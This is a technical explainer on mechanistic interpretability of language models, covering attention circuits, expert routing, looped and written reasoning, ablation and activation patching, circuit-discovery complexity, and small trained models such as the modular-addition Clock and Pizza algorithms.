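# Analysing language models by their parts: what attention, expert routing and reasoning loops explain, and where the analysis fails

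## The parts of a language model and how researchers separate them

A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that could come next. Most are transformers, which are stacks of layers that largely share one design. Training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside those layers, and no engineer decides what any one number is for. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work this out after training by treating the network as a set of parts and measuring what each part contributes to the output.

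Researchers start with the parts that the network's design already defines. Attention heads move information between words, and MLP blocks process each word's vector separately. Many recent models also contain "experts", of which only a few run at a time, and some models repeat whole layers or generate reasoning as text before they answer. An engineer can find each of these in the code, but a behaviour such as naming the city a landmark is in, or a skill such as arithmetic, may not divide into the same parts.

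### One token's way through the layers

Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", the model first looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding. Every layer then adds to the vector at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers affect one another only through what they add to it.

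An attention head brings in information from other positions. At the position of "in", it computes a weight for every position so far (the attention pattern), takes the weighted average of transformed copies of the vectors there, and adds the result to the stream at "in". One pair of matrices sets the weights and another pair sets what the head copies. An MLP block looks at a single position. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, puts each resulting number through a non-linear function (these numbers are the neurons), multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the update of one layer at position i in two steps, which come to this:

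x′ᵢ = xᵢ + Σₕ headₕ(x₁, …, xᵢ)

x″ᵢ = x′ᵢ + MLP(x′ᵢ)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix. This gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If the model has processed the prompt correctly, "Rome" gets one of the highest probabilities.

The parts look separable because every step in this chain is an addition. The final vector equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the heads and all the MLP blocks. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so the score of "Rome" is a sum with one term per component, and a researcher can list and sort these terms. The heads inside one layer can be separated in the same way. Most code stacks their results and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues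 show that this is algebraically the same as running each head alone and adding the outputs.

The sum is exact, but each term measures only how far a component pushes the score directly. It doesn't measure what the score would be without that component, because every later component takes its input from the stream and would then have computed something else. The equations above also leave out a step. Modern models rescale the vector before each block by a factor that depends on everything in it, so the terms add up only if we hold that factor fixed. The components also have to share the stream. According to Elhage and colleagues, a single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions a hundred to one.

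Some newer models use a more complicated form of addition. DeepSeek-AI's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two large open models with four parallel residual streams. Their update is X′ = BX + C·F(AX), where A combines the four streams into one input for the component F, C distributes F's output across the four streams, and B mixes the existing streams with each other. The model recomputes A, B and C for each token. An early layer's output may therefore be mixed differently across the streams by the time it reaches a late layer. *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) points out that most interpretability techniques implicitly assume a single stream.

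### Experts and the router

In a mixture-of-experts model, many smaller networks (the experts) take the place of the MLP block, and a small learned function, the router, picks a few of them for each token. Kim, Soro and Hwang (2026), in *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, set out the usual recipe. The router turns the token's vector x into one score zⱼ per expert. A softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₘ exp(zₘ). The layer keeps the k experts with the largest pⱼ, runs only those, and adds their weighted sum to the residual stream:

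y = Σ wⱼ Eⱼ(x), summed over the k selected experts

The weight wⱼ is either pⱼ itself or pⱼ divided by the total of the selected p's. With four experts, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k = 2, the numbers are these:

| Expert | Score | exp(score) | Softmax | Weight as it stands | Weight rescaled to sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
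| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | does not run | does not run |
| D | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 | does not run | does not run |

A and B together hold 0.88 of the probability, which *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) calls the retained mass. Without rescaling, the layer's output shrinks whenever the router spreads its scores widely. Some models pick the experts first and apply the softmax only to the selected experts' scores. The weights are again 0.73 and 0.27, because the terms for C and D cancel out of the ratio. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) describes this method for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that runs 4 of 32 experts per token in each of its 24 layers.

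Routing designs vary, and the differences affect how a routing record should be interpreted. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 384 routed experts in each layer and runs 6 of them per token, plus one shared expert that runs for every token. It scores the routed experts with a function other than softmax. In its first three expert layers, routing isn't learned, and a fixed hash function assigns experts by the token's number in the vocabulary. If one of those experts receives every instance of "Colosseum", that is a result of the hash function and not evidence that the expert has learned to specialise in Roman architecture.

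### Two mechanisms that share the name "reasoning loop"

People use "reasoning loop" for two mechanisms that have little in common inside the network.

In written reasoning, or chain of thought, the model generates a token, appends it to its own input and runs again from the bottom layer. If it has generated "The Colosseum is an amphitheatre in Italy", the next pass has that sentence as part of its input. Attention heads can also use the vectors computed at earlier positions, but the model computed those from tokens too, so the text so far determines everything the next pass has to work with. DeepSeek-V4 offers three reasoning settings, from no reasoning text to as much as possible, which DeepSeek-AI trained with different length penalties.

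A looped model repeats some of its layers before it outputs each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one with 3.5 billion parameters and three parts. A "prelude" of ordinary layers turns the tokens into vectors e. A core block then takes e and a hidden state s and returns a new state, starting from a random state s₀, so that s₁ = core(e, s₀), s₂ = core(e, s₁), and so on. The model produces no text between these rounds. A "coda" turns the last state into scores for the next token. Counting repeats, the trained model has an effective depth of 132 layers, though most of them are the same few layers run again.

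The term "latent reasoning" blurs the distinction further because it covers both looped layers and methods that pass vectors instead of words from one position to the next. *Parallel Loop Transformer for Efficient Test-Time Computation Scaling* (2025) classifies the first as vertical and the second as horizontal.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether looping can replace written reasoning. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that a looped model of about 3 billion parameters closed the gap to written reasoning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and cut the thinking time by a factor of 2.5. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) compared a looped model with a variant also fine-tuned to reason in text, and concluded that the two mechanisms complement each other. However, some of the gain could come from the extra training rather than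 from reasoning in text.

### Observing, switching off, swapping

The easiest way to study a part is to record what it does while the model runs. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of the two DeepSeek-V4 models, on 512 passages of web text. It found that a typical attention or expert layer exchanges information mainly with about two of the four residual streams, and that the streams hardly mix in the upper half of the network. Recording alone can't show whether the weak connections matter, since a connection with a small weight may still carry information the model needs.

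Ablation switches a component off and measures how much worse the model performs. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over many inputs. When Zhao and colleagues removed the mixing between streams in layers 22 to 42, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 1.9%. Removing it in layers 0 to 21 raised perplexity by 41%, but freezing each of those early mixing steps at its average setting raised it by only 0.2%. Together, the two early-layer tests show that the model needs the early mixing but works almost as well without adjusting it to each token, at least on the text and six benchmarks they tried.

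Ablation can also disrupt more of the model than the researcher intended. Kim and colleagues cut a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters from 8 active experts per token to 2, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 88.0% to 1.0%. When they corrected only the average and spread of each layer's output, with the other six experts still off, accuracy rose to 68.5%. Much of the drop therefore came from a change in scale rather than from losing mathematical ability held in those six experts. If the experts' outputs are of similar length and point in mostly unrelated directions, the squared length of the mixture is roughly proportional to the sum of the squared weights. In the table above, with rescaled weights, that sum is 0.48 when all four experts run, 0.61 with two and 1 with one. Running fewer experts makes the output larger than those the later layers were trained on.

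Activation patching, a more precise method, copies a component's activation from one run into another, so the replacement is at least a value the model does produce. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the output of one component, such as an MLP block, then runs the Colosseum prompt and replaces the same block's output with the saved one. If the score of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, the block was passing on information about the landmark. Repeating this for every block shows which ones pass on that information.

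The direction of copying determines what the experiment shows. If the Colosseum prompt is the clean one and the Louvre prompt the corrupted one, copying activations from the corrupted run into the clean run (noising) shows which activations are necessary for the model to keep answering "Rome". Copying from clean to corrupted (denoising) shows which are sufficient to restore that answer. When the answer requires two components jointly, noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both, while denoising one alone does not restore the answer. When either component is sufficient, noising one changes nothing because the other still produces the answer, and only denoising reveals them. Heimersheim and Nanda note that real transformers contain both arrangements, including backup heads that take over when another head fails.

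Peng and colleagues combined the two ideas in a four-stream model of 781 million parameters by zeroing two streams at once and then restoring one. For streams 0 and 1, restoring stream 0 undid 84% of the damage on average, and restoring stream 1 undid 59%. Each stream was therefore only partly enough to undo the damage, and the two were not interchangeable.

Patching traces only the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts require a place as the answer, so patching doesn't show which parts of the model represent that requirement.

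### Estimating by gradients, and training again

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component and every prompt. According to *AtP* (2024), a paper on faster methods, the largest models can have billions of components to test when researchers divide them into small units.

Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate. If M is the quantity of interest, for instance the score of "Rome" minus that of "Paris", and a component's activation is a in one run and a′ in the other, then

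estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

The method in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) needs two forward passes and one backward pass to get this figure for every connection in the network. Its formula assumes the model is linear, which causes errors where the model is curved. If M = a² and patching moves a from 1 to 3, the true effect is 9 − 1 = 8, but the gradient at a = 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of the error in practice to this kind of curvature and corrects for it with a second-order term, which supplies the missing 4 in this example. The error can also be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which is few enough to patch exactly.

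Researchers can also train a model again with one part changed, which takes more compute than any other method. Geiping and colleagues trained a second copy of their looped architecture in which the data passed through the core block only once. This copy was trained on 180 billion tokens and the main model on 795 billion, so a fair comparison has to use the main model's checkpoint at 180 billion tokens. Ablating the loops in a finished model shows how much that model relies on them, whereas a model retrained without them can learn to compensate. The retrained copy is therefore a different network, and its inner workings are no guide to those of the original.

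### What counts as a circuit

Researchers usually present the components these methods identify as a circuit, a small set of components and connections that they consider responsible for one behaviour. They claim that the circuit is necessary, meaning that ablating it removes the behaviour, and sufficient, meaning that it produces the behaviour without the rest of the model. They measure sufficiency, under the name faithfulness, by ablating everything outside the circuit and comparing what remains with the full model.

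*Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives an example from a language model built to be easy to separate into parts. It tests how a circuit of 11 neurons affects the probability that the model assigns to "eat" as the next token. The model kept 95% of the original probability when all other neurons were set to zero, a faithfulness of 0.95, and 20% when only those 11 were set to zero. The circuit is therefore close to sufficient for this behaviour, and mostly but not wholly necessary.

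A circuit can score high just by being large, since the whole model is perfectly faithful to itself and also necessary. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) observes that faithfulness climbs quickly as a circuit grows but reaches 1 only after many minor connections are added, so researchers tend to stop a little short of 1. *MechRL* (2026) adds a sensible control, replacing the circuit with a random one of the same size to see whether the score collapses. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour.

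### Explaining a behaviour and predicting a capability

Suppose someone found a perfect circuit for "The Colosseum is in". We would know how the model arrives at "Rome" on prompts of that kind, but not how many other landmarks it can place or whether it can debug a program. Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching supports no claims beyond the prompts used. Whether a part explains a particular behaviour and whether knowing the parts predicts what the whole model can do are therefore separate questions.

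Looped models are designed so that their core block can run repeatedly, but researchers have to run the models to learn whether the extra rounds help. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that performance typically peaks at some number of rounds and then drops sharply.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains a model further so that a behaviour is concentrated in a smaller circuit. It reports that the resulting circuits are better at predicting where the original model will fail than circuits of the same size taken directly from that model. This is a harder test than faithfulness, but it still covers one behaviour at a time. To show that knowing the parts helps predict capability, researchers would have to use them to predict the whole model's scores on tasks that played no role in finding the parts, and do so more accurately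 than someone who knows only the model's size and past results.

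## What can be derived from the architecture alone

Some facts about a language model follow from the equations its layers compute, so they hold whatever weights training produces. Elhage and colleagues derived several of them for a simplified transformer with attention heads but no MLP blocks or rescaling of the residual stream. Real language models have both, so the results apply to them only partly.

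### Where a head reads and what it copies

An attention head has four matrices, which researchers label Q, K, V and O (for query, key, value and output). To work out how much to take from an earlier position j, the head at position i multiplies its own vector by Q and the earlier vector by K, then takes the dot product:

scoreᵢⱼ = (Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ) = xᵢᵀ(QᵀK)xⱼ

A softmax over all positions up to i turns the scores into the attention pattern, with weights Aᵢⱼ. (Real models also divide the scores by a constant first.) The other two matrices transform what the head takes:

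headᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(OV)xⱼ

The four matrices affect the head's output only through two products, QᵀK and OV, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit and the OV circuit. "Circuit" here means a product of matrices. The two circuits are independent, so replacing O and V would not change this head's attention pattern.

In a one-layer model, xⱼ is the embedding of the token at position j, if we ignore how the model encodes position. We can then multiply each circuit out into a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK table gives the attention score between any two tokens, and the OV table gives how attending to a token changes the score of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries, which is too many to read, but a researcher can search them for large values.

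The split between the QK and OV circuits also explains an odd kind of mistake. Suppose a head uses an earlier "keep" to raise the score of "mind" after "in" and of "bay" after "at". The QK circuit connects "keep" only with the current word, and the OV circuit connects it only with the next word, so the same head must also raise the scores of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors like this in the heads of trained one-layer models.

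### Two heads that continue a repeated sequence

Given the sequence A B C A, a sensible guess for the next token is B, because B followed A the last time. A one-layer model can't use this rule, because its attention score for position 2 depends on the token B and the current token A, and the vector at position 2 contains no information about the A just before it. The model may still predict B if B often follows A in its training text.

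With two layers it becomes possible. Suppose a head in the first layer always attends to the position directly before its own and copies the token from there. If P is that head's OV product, the stream at position j now contains xⱼ + Pxⱼ₋₁. For a head in the second layer, the score includes these two terms:

xᵢᵀ(QᵀK)xⱼ + xᵢᵀ(QᵀK)Pxⱼ₋₁

The remaining terms come from the first head's effect on the query, and we can ignore them here. The second term compares the current token with the token before position j. If QᵀKP gives a large number when those two tokens are the same and roughly zero otherwise, the second head attends to the token right after an earlier copy of the current token. Its OV circuit then copies that token into the prediction.

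Here is the calculation for A B C A with a start token in front, a score of 5 for a match and 0 for everything else:

| Position | Token | What the first head adds | Score from position 4 | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | start | 0 | 0.007 |
| 1 | A | start | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.974 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

Almost all the attention goes to position 2, so the second head copies B. Elhage and colleagues call it an induction head, and they call this way of combining heads K-composition because the first head's output enters the second head's key. They also found induction heads in a trained two-layer attention-only model, where the heads worked even on repeated sequences of random tokens. Knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help on such sequences, so this is good evidence that the heads follow the rule above. We can't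 derive how much a large model relies on such heads, so researchers have to measure it by ablation.

Heads can also combine through the query (Q-composition) or through what they copy (V-composition). In V-composition, the second head copies information that the first head has already moved. If each head copies from the previous position, the pair copies from two positions back. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head.

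### Too many paths to read

To describe a whole attention-only model, Elhage and colleagues run it once, record every attention pattern, and then run it again with those patterns held fixed. The second run involves only additions and matrix multiplications, so the logits are a sum over all the paths a token's vector can take to the output. At each layer, the vector can either stay in the residual stream or pass through one of the H heads. That makes 1 + H options per layer and (1 + H)ᴸ paths through L layers.

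A model with two layers of 12 attention heads has 169 paths: one that skips every head, 24 through a single head and 144 through a pair. That is few enough for a researcher to examine each one. With twelve layers of 12 heads, there are 13¹² paths, or about 2.3 × 10¹³, and listing them at a million per second would take about nine months.

Researchers can instead measure paths in groups. With the attention patterns fixed, they run the model with no head outputs, then with the outputs the heads would produce from the embeddings alone, then with the outputs they would produce from that second run, and so on. Each run includes paths through one more head than the last, so a twelve-layer model needs only about as many runs as it has layers. In the two-layer model, the paths through two heads together made little difference to prediction quality, so ignoring them was safe. However, Elhage and colleagues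 suspect that such paths matter more in larger models.

Holding the attention patterns fixed also leaves much unexplained, including the induction head, which works by changing an attention pattern. The attention score of one second-layer head has 13 options on the query side and 13 on the key side, which gives 169 terms. The softmax then combines these terms in a way that can't be split into separate contributions.

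The method doesn't work for MLP blocks, because their neurons apply a non-linear function to a sum. For example, a neuron might let positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. If one head contributes 3 and another −2, the neuron outputs 1. Separately, the two contributions would give 3 and 0, so we can't say how much of the output belongs to which head. We could record which neurons are on and hold that fixed too, but then every neuron becomes another route, and a typical layer has thousands. MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues conclude that researchers can understand less than the remaining third without understanding MLP blocks, since many heads interact with them.

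### What fits into one pass

Path counting gives the routes that information can take. Each layer can only build on earlier ones, and complexity theorists use this constraint to prove that the architecture cannot solve some problems, whatever the weights are.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve any problem outside a class called TC⁰ in one pass. This class contains the problems that networks of logic gates (AND, OR, NOT and majority vote) can solve with the same number of layers for every input length and a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in that length. The proof assumes that the number of bits the model uses to store each number grows at most in proportion to log n, where n is the input length.

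*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) discusses two problems that are probably outside TC⁰. The first is graph connectivity, which means deciding whether a network of points contains a route from one point to another. The second is recognising regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can check by reading one token at a time. Some of these patterns are easy, but others are hard. One hard case is tracking where each of five cups ends up when every token is an instruction to rearrange them. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than the classes these problems belong to, but nobody has proved it.

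The limit applies to inputs of unlimited length. For shorter ones, a good strategy is to combine the rearrangements in pairs, which we can do without knowing where the cups started. Eight rearrangements become four, then two, then one, which takes three rounds instead of eight steps. A sequence of 1,024 takes ten rounds, and a sequence of n takes log₂ n, rounded up.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a looped model can do this. The model repeats a block of eight layers, then runs nine final layers, and the same weights work for inputs of any length. If each layer can have its own weights, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for n tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. A 32-layer model can therefore handle 64 tokens and an 80-layer model about 262,000. The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which are the results without rounding.

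For graph connectivity, transformers need 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n points, so 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for 2.1 billion. Merrill and Sabharwal call the limits at 80 layers practically unbounded. That seems too optimistic here, because their construction also needs n³ blank tokens to hold intermediate results, which would exceed the context window long before the number of layers became the limit. It needs about two million blank tokens for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion.

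Extra width is a poor substitute for depth, because a model with a fixed number of layers is still confined to TC⁰ if its width grows only polynomially with the input length n. The same is true if the model writes out a number of reasoning steps proportional to log n. But about n steps are enough to track the cups, since the model can write down their arrangement after each instruction.

If another widely held conjecture is true, depth that grows with log n is still not enough for some problems that an ordinary computer solves quickly, such as working out the output of an arbitrary logic circuit.

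### Written steps against loops

Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, generalise the comparison by representing a computation as a diagram of small operations, with arrows from each operation to those that need its result. Written reasoning can carry out the operations one after another, so the number of steps is proportional to the number of operations. In each round, a looped model can carry out every operation whose inputs are ready, so the number of rounds is proportional to the length of the longest chain of arrows. Combining 1,024 rearrangements in pairs takes 1,023 operations, but the longest chain has ten.

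In this comparison, Xu and Sato let the looped model's parameter count grow with the number of operations, whereas for written reasoning it depends only on how complicated a single operation is. They also allow a different model for each input length, so their guarantee is much weaker than Merrill and Sabharwal's, which uses a single set of weights. Each round of looping takes more computation than a written step, because the looped model recomputes every position. Xu and Sato argue that the waiting time is nevertheless comparable, since generating one token at a time leaves much of the hardware idle.

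A looped model can in theory also imitate written reasoning. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) proves this with a construction that masks some of the updates in each round. According to Xu and Sato, a looped model needs no more rounds than the written reasoning has steps, provided the model writing it always picks the same token after the same text.

Written reasoning has an advantage over a looped model if tokens are picked at random, as they are in most chatbots. Xu and Sato prove that it can then estimate the number of solutions to some problems for which a looped model without randomness can't feasibly compute the exact number. An example of a counting problem is finding how many ways a map can be coloured so that no neighbouring countries match. The advantage comes from the randomness, not the text, so the result may not apply to a looped model that also had random numbers.

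### A possible solution may not be a learned one

These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. It starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them to reduce the error on the training data. The negative results are stronger, because if no weights can solve a problem, training can't find any.

Merrill and Sabharwal tested their formula on a version of the cups problem. They trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences, keeping the best of several training runs for each depth, and measured how many tokens each model could process with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling that number took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in their formula. Width helped much less; doubling it in 6-layer models added only about seven tokens.

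The trained models also did better than the proof guarantees. For 24 layers, the formula guarantees 16 tokens, but the line Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their results gives about 310 tokens. Part of the gap may come from the 95% threshold, since the construction in the proof never makes mistakes. Even so, the formula does not set an upper limit on what a model of a given depth can do.

However, these models were trained only on this one task, with the correct answer given after every token. Training on ordinary text provides far less guidance, so we can't infer from a language model's depth alone whether it has learned to keep track of anything.

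### When two algorithms fit the same network

There are also proofs about what researchers can learn from taking a model apart. One problem is that several explanations may be equally correct.

Take a small network that reads three bits a, b and c, and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Write a ⊕ b for "1 if a and b differ, otherwise 0". The right answer is then a ⊕ b ⊕ c, and we could compute it by combining a and b first or by combining b and c first. Suppose the network's hidden layer holds three numbers:

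p = a ⊕ b, q = b ⊕ c, r = b

and its output is p ⊕ q ⊕ r. This is correct because b appears three times and two of the copies cancel out.

To test the first algorithm, which combines a and b first, we copy p from a run on another input, as in activation patching. The output becomes p′ ⊕ c, exactly as if we had replaced the algorithm's intermediate result. To test the second, which combines b and c first, we copy q instead. The output becomes a ⊕ q′, which again matches replacing the intermediate result. Both algorithms pass every such test, so more data wouldn't help us choose between them.

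Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, cite a proof by Méloux and colleagues (2025) that many algorithms can match one network in this sense. Circuits have this problem too. If two heads copy the same answer and either is enough, each belongs to a different sufficient circuit. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls this perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery, since the circuit researchers find for a behaviour can depend on how they do the analysis.

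How serious this is depends on what the explanation is for. Either algorithm can correctly predict what happens when p or q changes, but the question of which one the network "really" uses may have no answer. Stricter criteria would help, such as requiring an explanation to also account for how the network behaves on other tasks, but they could leave us with no explanation.

### Finding the smallest circuit is hard

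A researcher who would accept any of several circuits still has to find one. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analyse this problem for MLPs, treating single neurons as the parts. In one version, the researcher has a network, one input and a size limit, and looks for a set of neurons within the limit that alone gives the same output as the whole network on that input.

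Many problems of this kind are provably NP-hard. No algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. Trying every combination is impractical, since there are about 2 × 10²⁵ ways to choose 11 neurons from 1,000. The task remains hard even in shallow networks, and for many of these problems the standard approximation methods come with no guarantee.

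Adolfi and colleagues also distinguish circuits that match the network on known inputs from circuits that match it on all possible inputs, and find that the two kinds are not equally hard to find. They think this helps explain why some circuits look faithful in an experiment but fail elsewhere.

These are worst-case results, and trained networks may be much easier to analyse than the hardest ones a mathematician can construct. Adolfi and colleagues answer that researchers know too little about the problems they will face to count on that. This is a good reason not to promise a general method, but it doesn't show that the language models in use today are hard cases. Researchers also often search among whole heads and blocks, and a model has far fewer of these than neurons.

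Another option is to accept a weaker result. Adolfi and colleagues prove that some of these are easy to find, such as a sufficient circuit that contains at least one neuron it can't do without. If we remove neurons one at a time in a fixed order, removing one of them must break the behaviour, because the full network works and an empty one doesn't. By halving the range each time, we can find such a point among 1,000 neurons in about ten tests. The circuit just before the break is sufficient and contains a neuron it needs, though many of its other neurons may be unnecessary.

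Most researchers use fast methods without guarantees. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents one whose running time grows roughly with the square of the number of places it considers in the model. A method that fast can't find the smallest sufficient circuit in every case unless P = NP, but it may still find useful ones.

### Maps that make any algorithm fit

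Each hidden number in the three-bit network had a clear meaning, but in a language model the value that an algorithm needs may be spread over many dimensions. Researchers therefore train a map that converts the activations into new coordinates, replace one coordinate with its value from another run, and convert back. If the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts, they take this as evidence that the model implements the algorithm. This idea is called causal abstraction, and most researchers allow only linear maps.

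Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction the test is uninformative, because some map will make any algorithm fit any network that meets certain conditions. It must be possible to list the inputs, no layer may lose information about the input, and every possible output must result from some hidden state in each layer. The network must also have enough neurons for the algorithm's steps and solve the task correctly. These conditions are plausible for many language models, although they acknowledge that some models violate them.

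The map can perform the computation that we attribute to the network. If a hidden state still contains the whole input, a complicated enough map can recover the input, run the algorithm itself and output a hidden state that produces the required answer.

Their experiments suggest that this problem also arises in practice. In one task, a model reads a sentence in which one person gives something to another, and has to name the recipient. With a non-linear map, they could match an algorithm for this task perfectly to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They also got a good match for two small trained models that can't do the task. In a separate experiment on a small network, certain values seemed easier to find in the early layers than in the third when they used linear maps, but this difference disappeared with non-linear maps.

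The theorem only proves that a perfect map exists, and Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting. A map they trained on sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with other names. Testing on new inputs therefore catches at least some false matches, though in their other experiments the maps did work on new inputs.

Researchers can also keep to linear maps, to which the proof doesn't apply. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million parameters, the success of linear maps rose over training roughly in line with the model's ability, as we would hope. But this approach only works if the model stores the relevant information linearly, which the test assumes and so can't establish. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task. Activation patching of whole heads or blocks avoids this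 particular problem because it involves no trained map.

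## Small trained models whose algorithm can be checked

Researchers often train a small model on a task they fully understand, such as adding two numbers, to see which algorithms training finds. They can run the model on every possible input and compare the results with what their explanation predicts. Some researchers also build a known algorithm into the model during training, so they can check whether an explanation of its parts is correct.

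### Addition on a circle

Modular addition starts again from zero at a fixed number, as a clock does. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113. The model had four attention heads and 512 neurons, and its training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it answered nearly all of the others correctly. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

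The embedding places each number a on a circle by storing cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. The attention heads and the MLP block then combine the two numbers with a pair of trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The final matrices give each possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

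A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

We can follow 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30° and k is 1. The number 10 sits at 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87, and 3 sits at 90°, with cosine 0 and sine 1. The identities give a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5 for the sum. That is an angle of 30°, or 1 o'clock, and the scores agree:

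| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | −1 |

With 113 numbers on one circle, an answer that is off by one could score 0.998, which is hard to tell from the correct answer's 1. The trained model avoids this by adding up the scores from five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Neighbouring numbers are far apart on most of these circles, so if all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

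Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by intervening on the model. They replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas built from sines and cosines, and the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by only 3%. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. Deleting the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of these frequencies out of the MLP block raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing all 113 answers with equal probability.

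The steps of this algorithm don't correspond neatly to the model's components. All five circles share the same embedding and MLP block, though most neurons work with only one circle. Two heads help multiply the sines and cosines, while the other two mainly make the embeddings larger. We would therefore learn little about the method from a list of heads and blocks until someone had worked out the mathematics.

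Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could look for them in earlier versions of the model. The circuit formed gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while the error on unseen pairs stayed flat. That error dropped suddenly later, as training removed the memorised answers. Examining the parts therefore revealed progress that the error did not show. However, the researchers needed the finished model to identify the frequencies, and they say their measures can't predict when the error will suddenly drop.

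### The same task with a different method

Zhong, Liu and colleagues call this method the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), and show that a very similar transformer solves the task differently. They trained two networks to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention weights are all fixed at the same value. The Clock requires multiplying information about the two numbers, which fixed attention can't do.

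The network with fixed attention takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle instead. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on a line through the centre at an angle of 15°. The midpoints of 0 and 1, of 5 and 8, and of every other pair that adds up to 1 lie on the same line. The network only has to identify the line closest to the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm, because the areas closest to each line look like slices. An MLP block can carry it out easily, since the algorithm needs absolute values rather than products.

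The two methods produce different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

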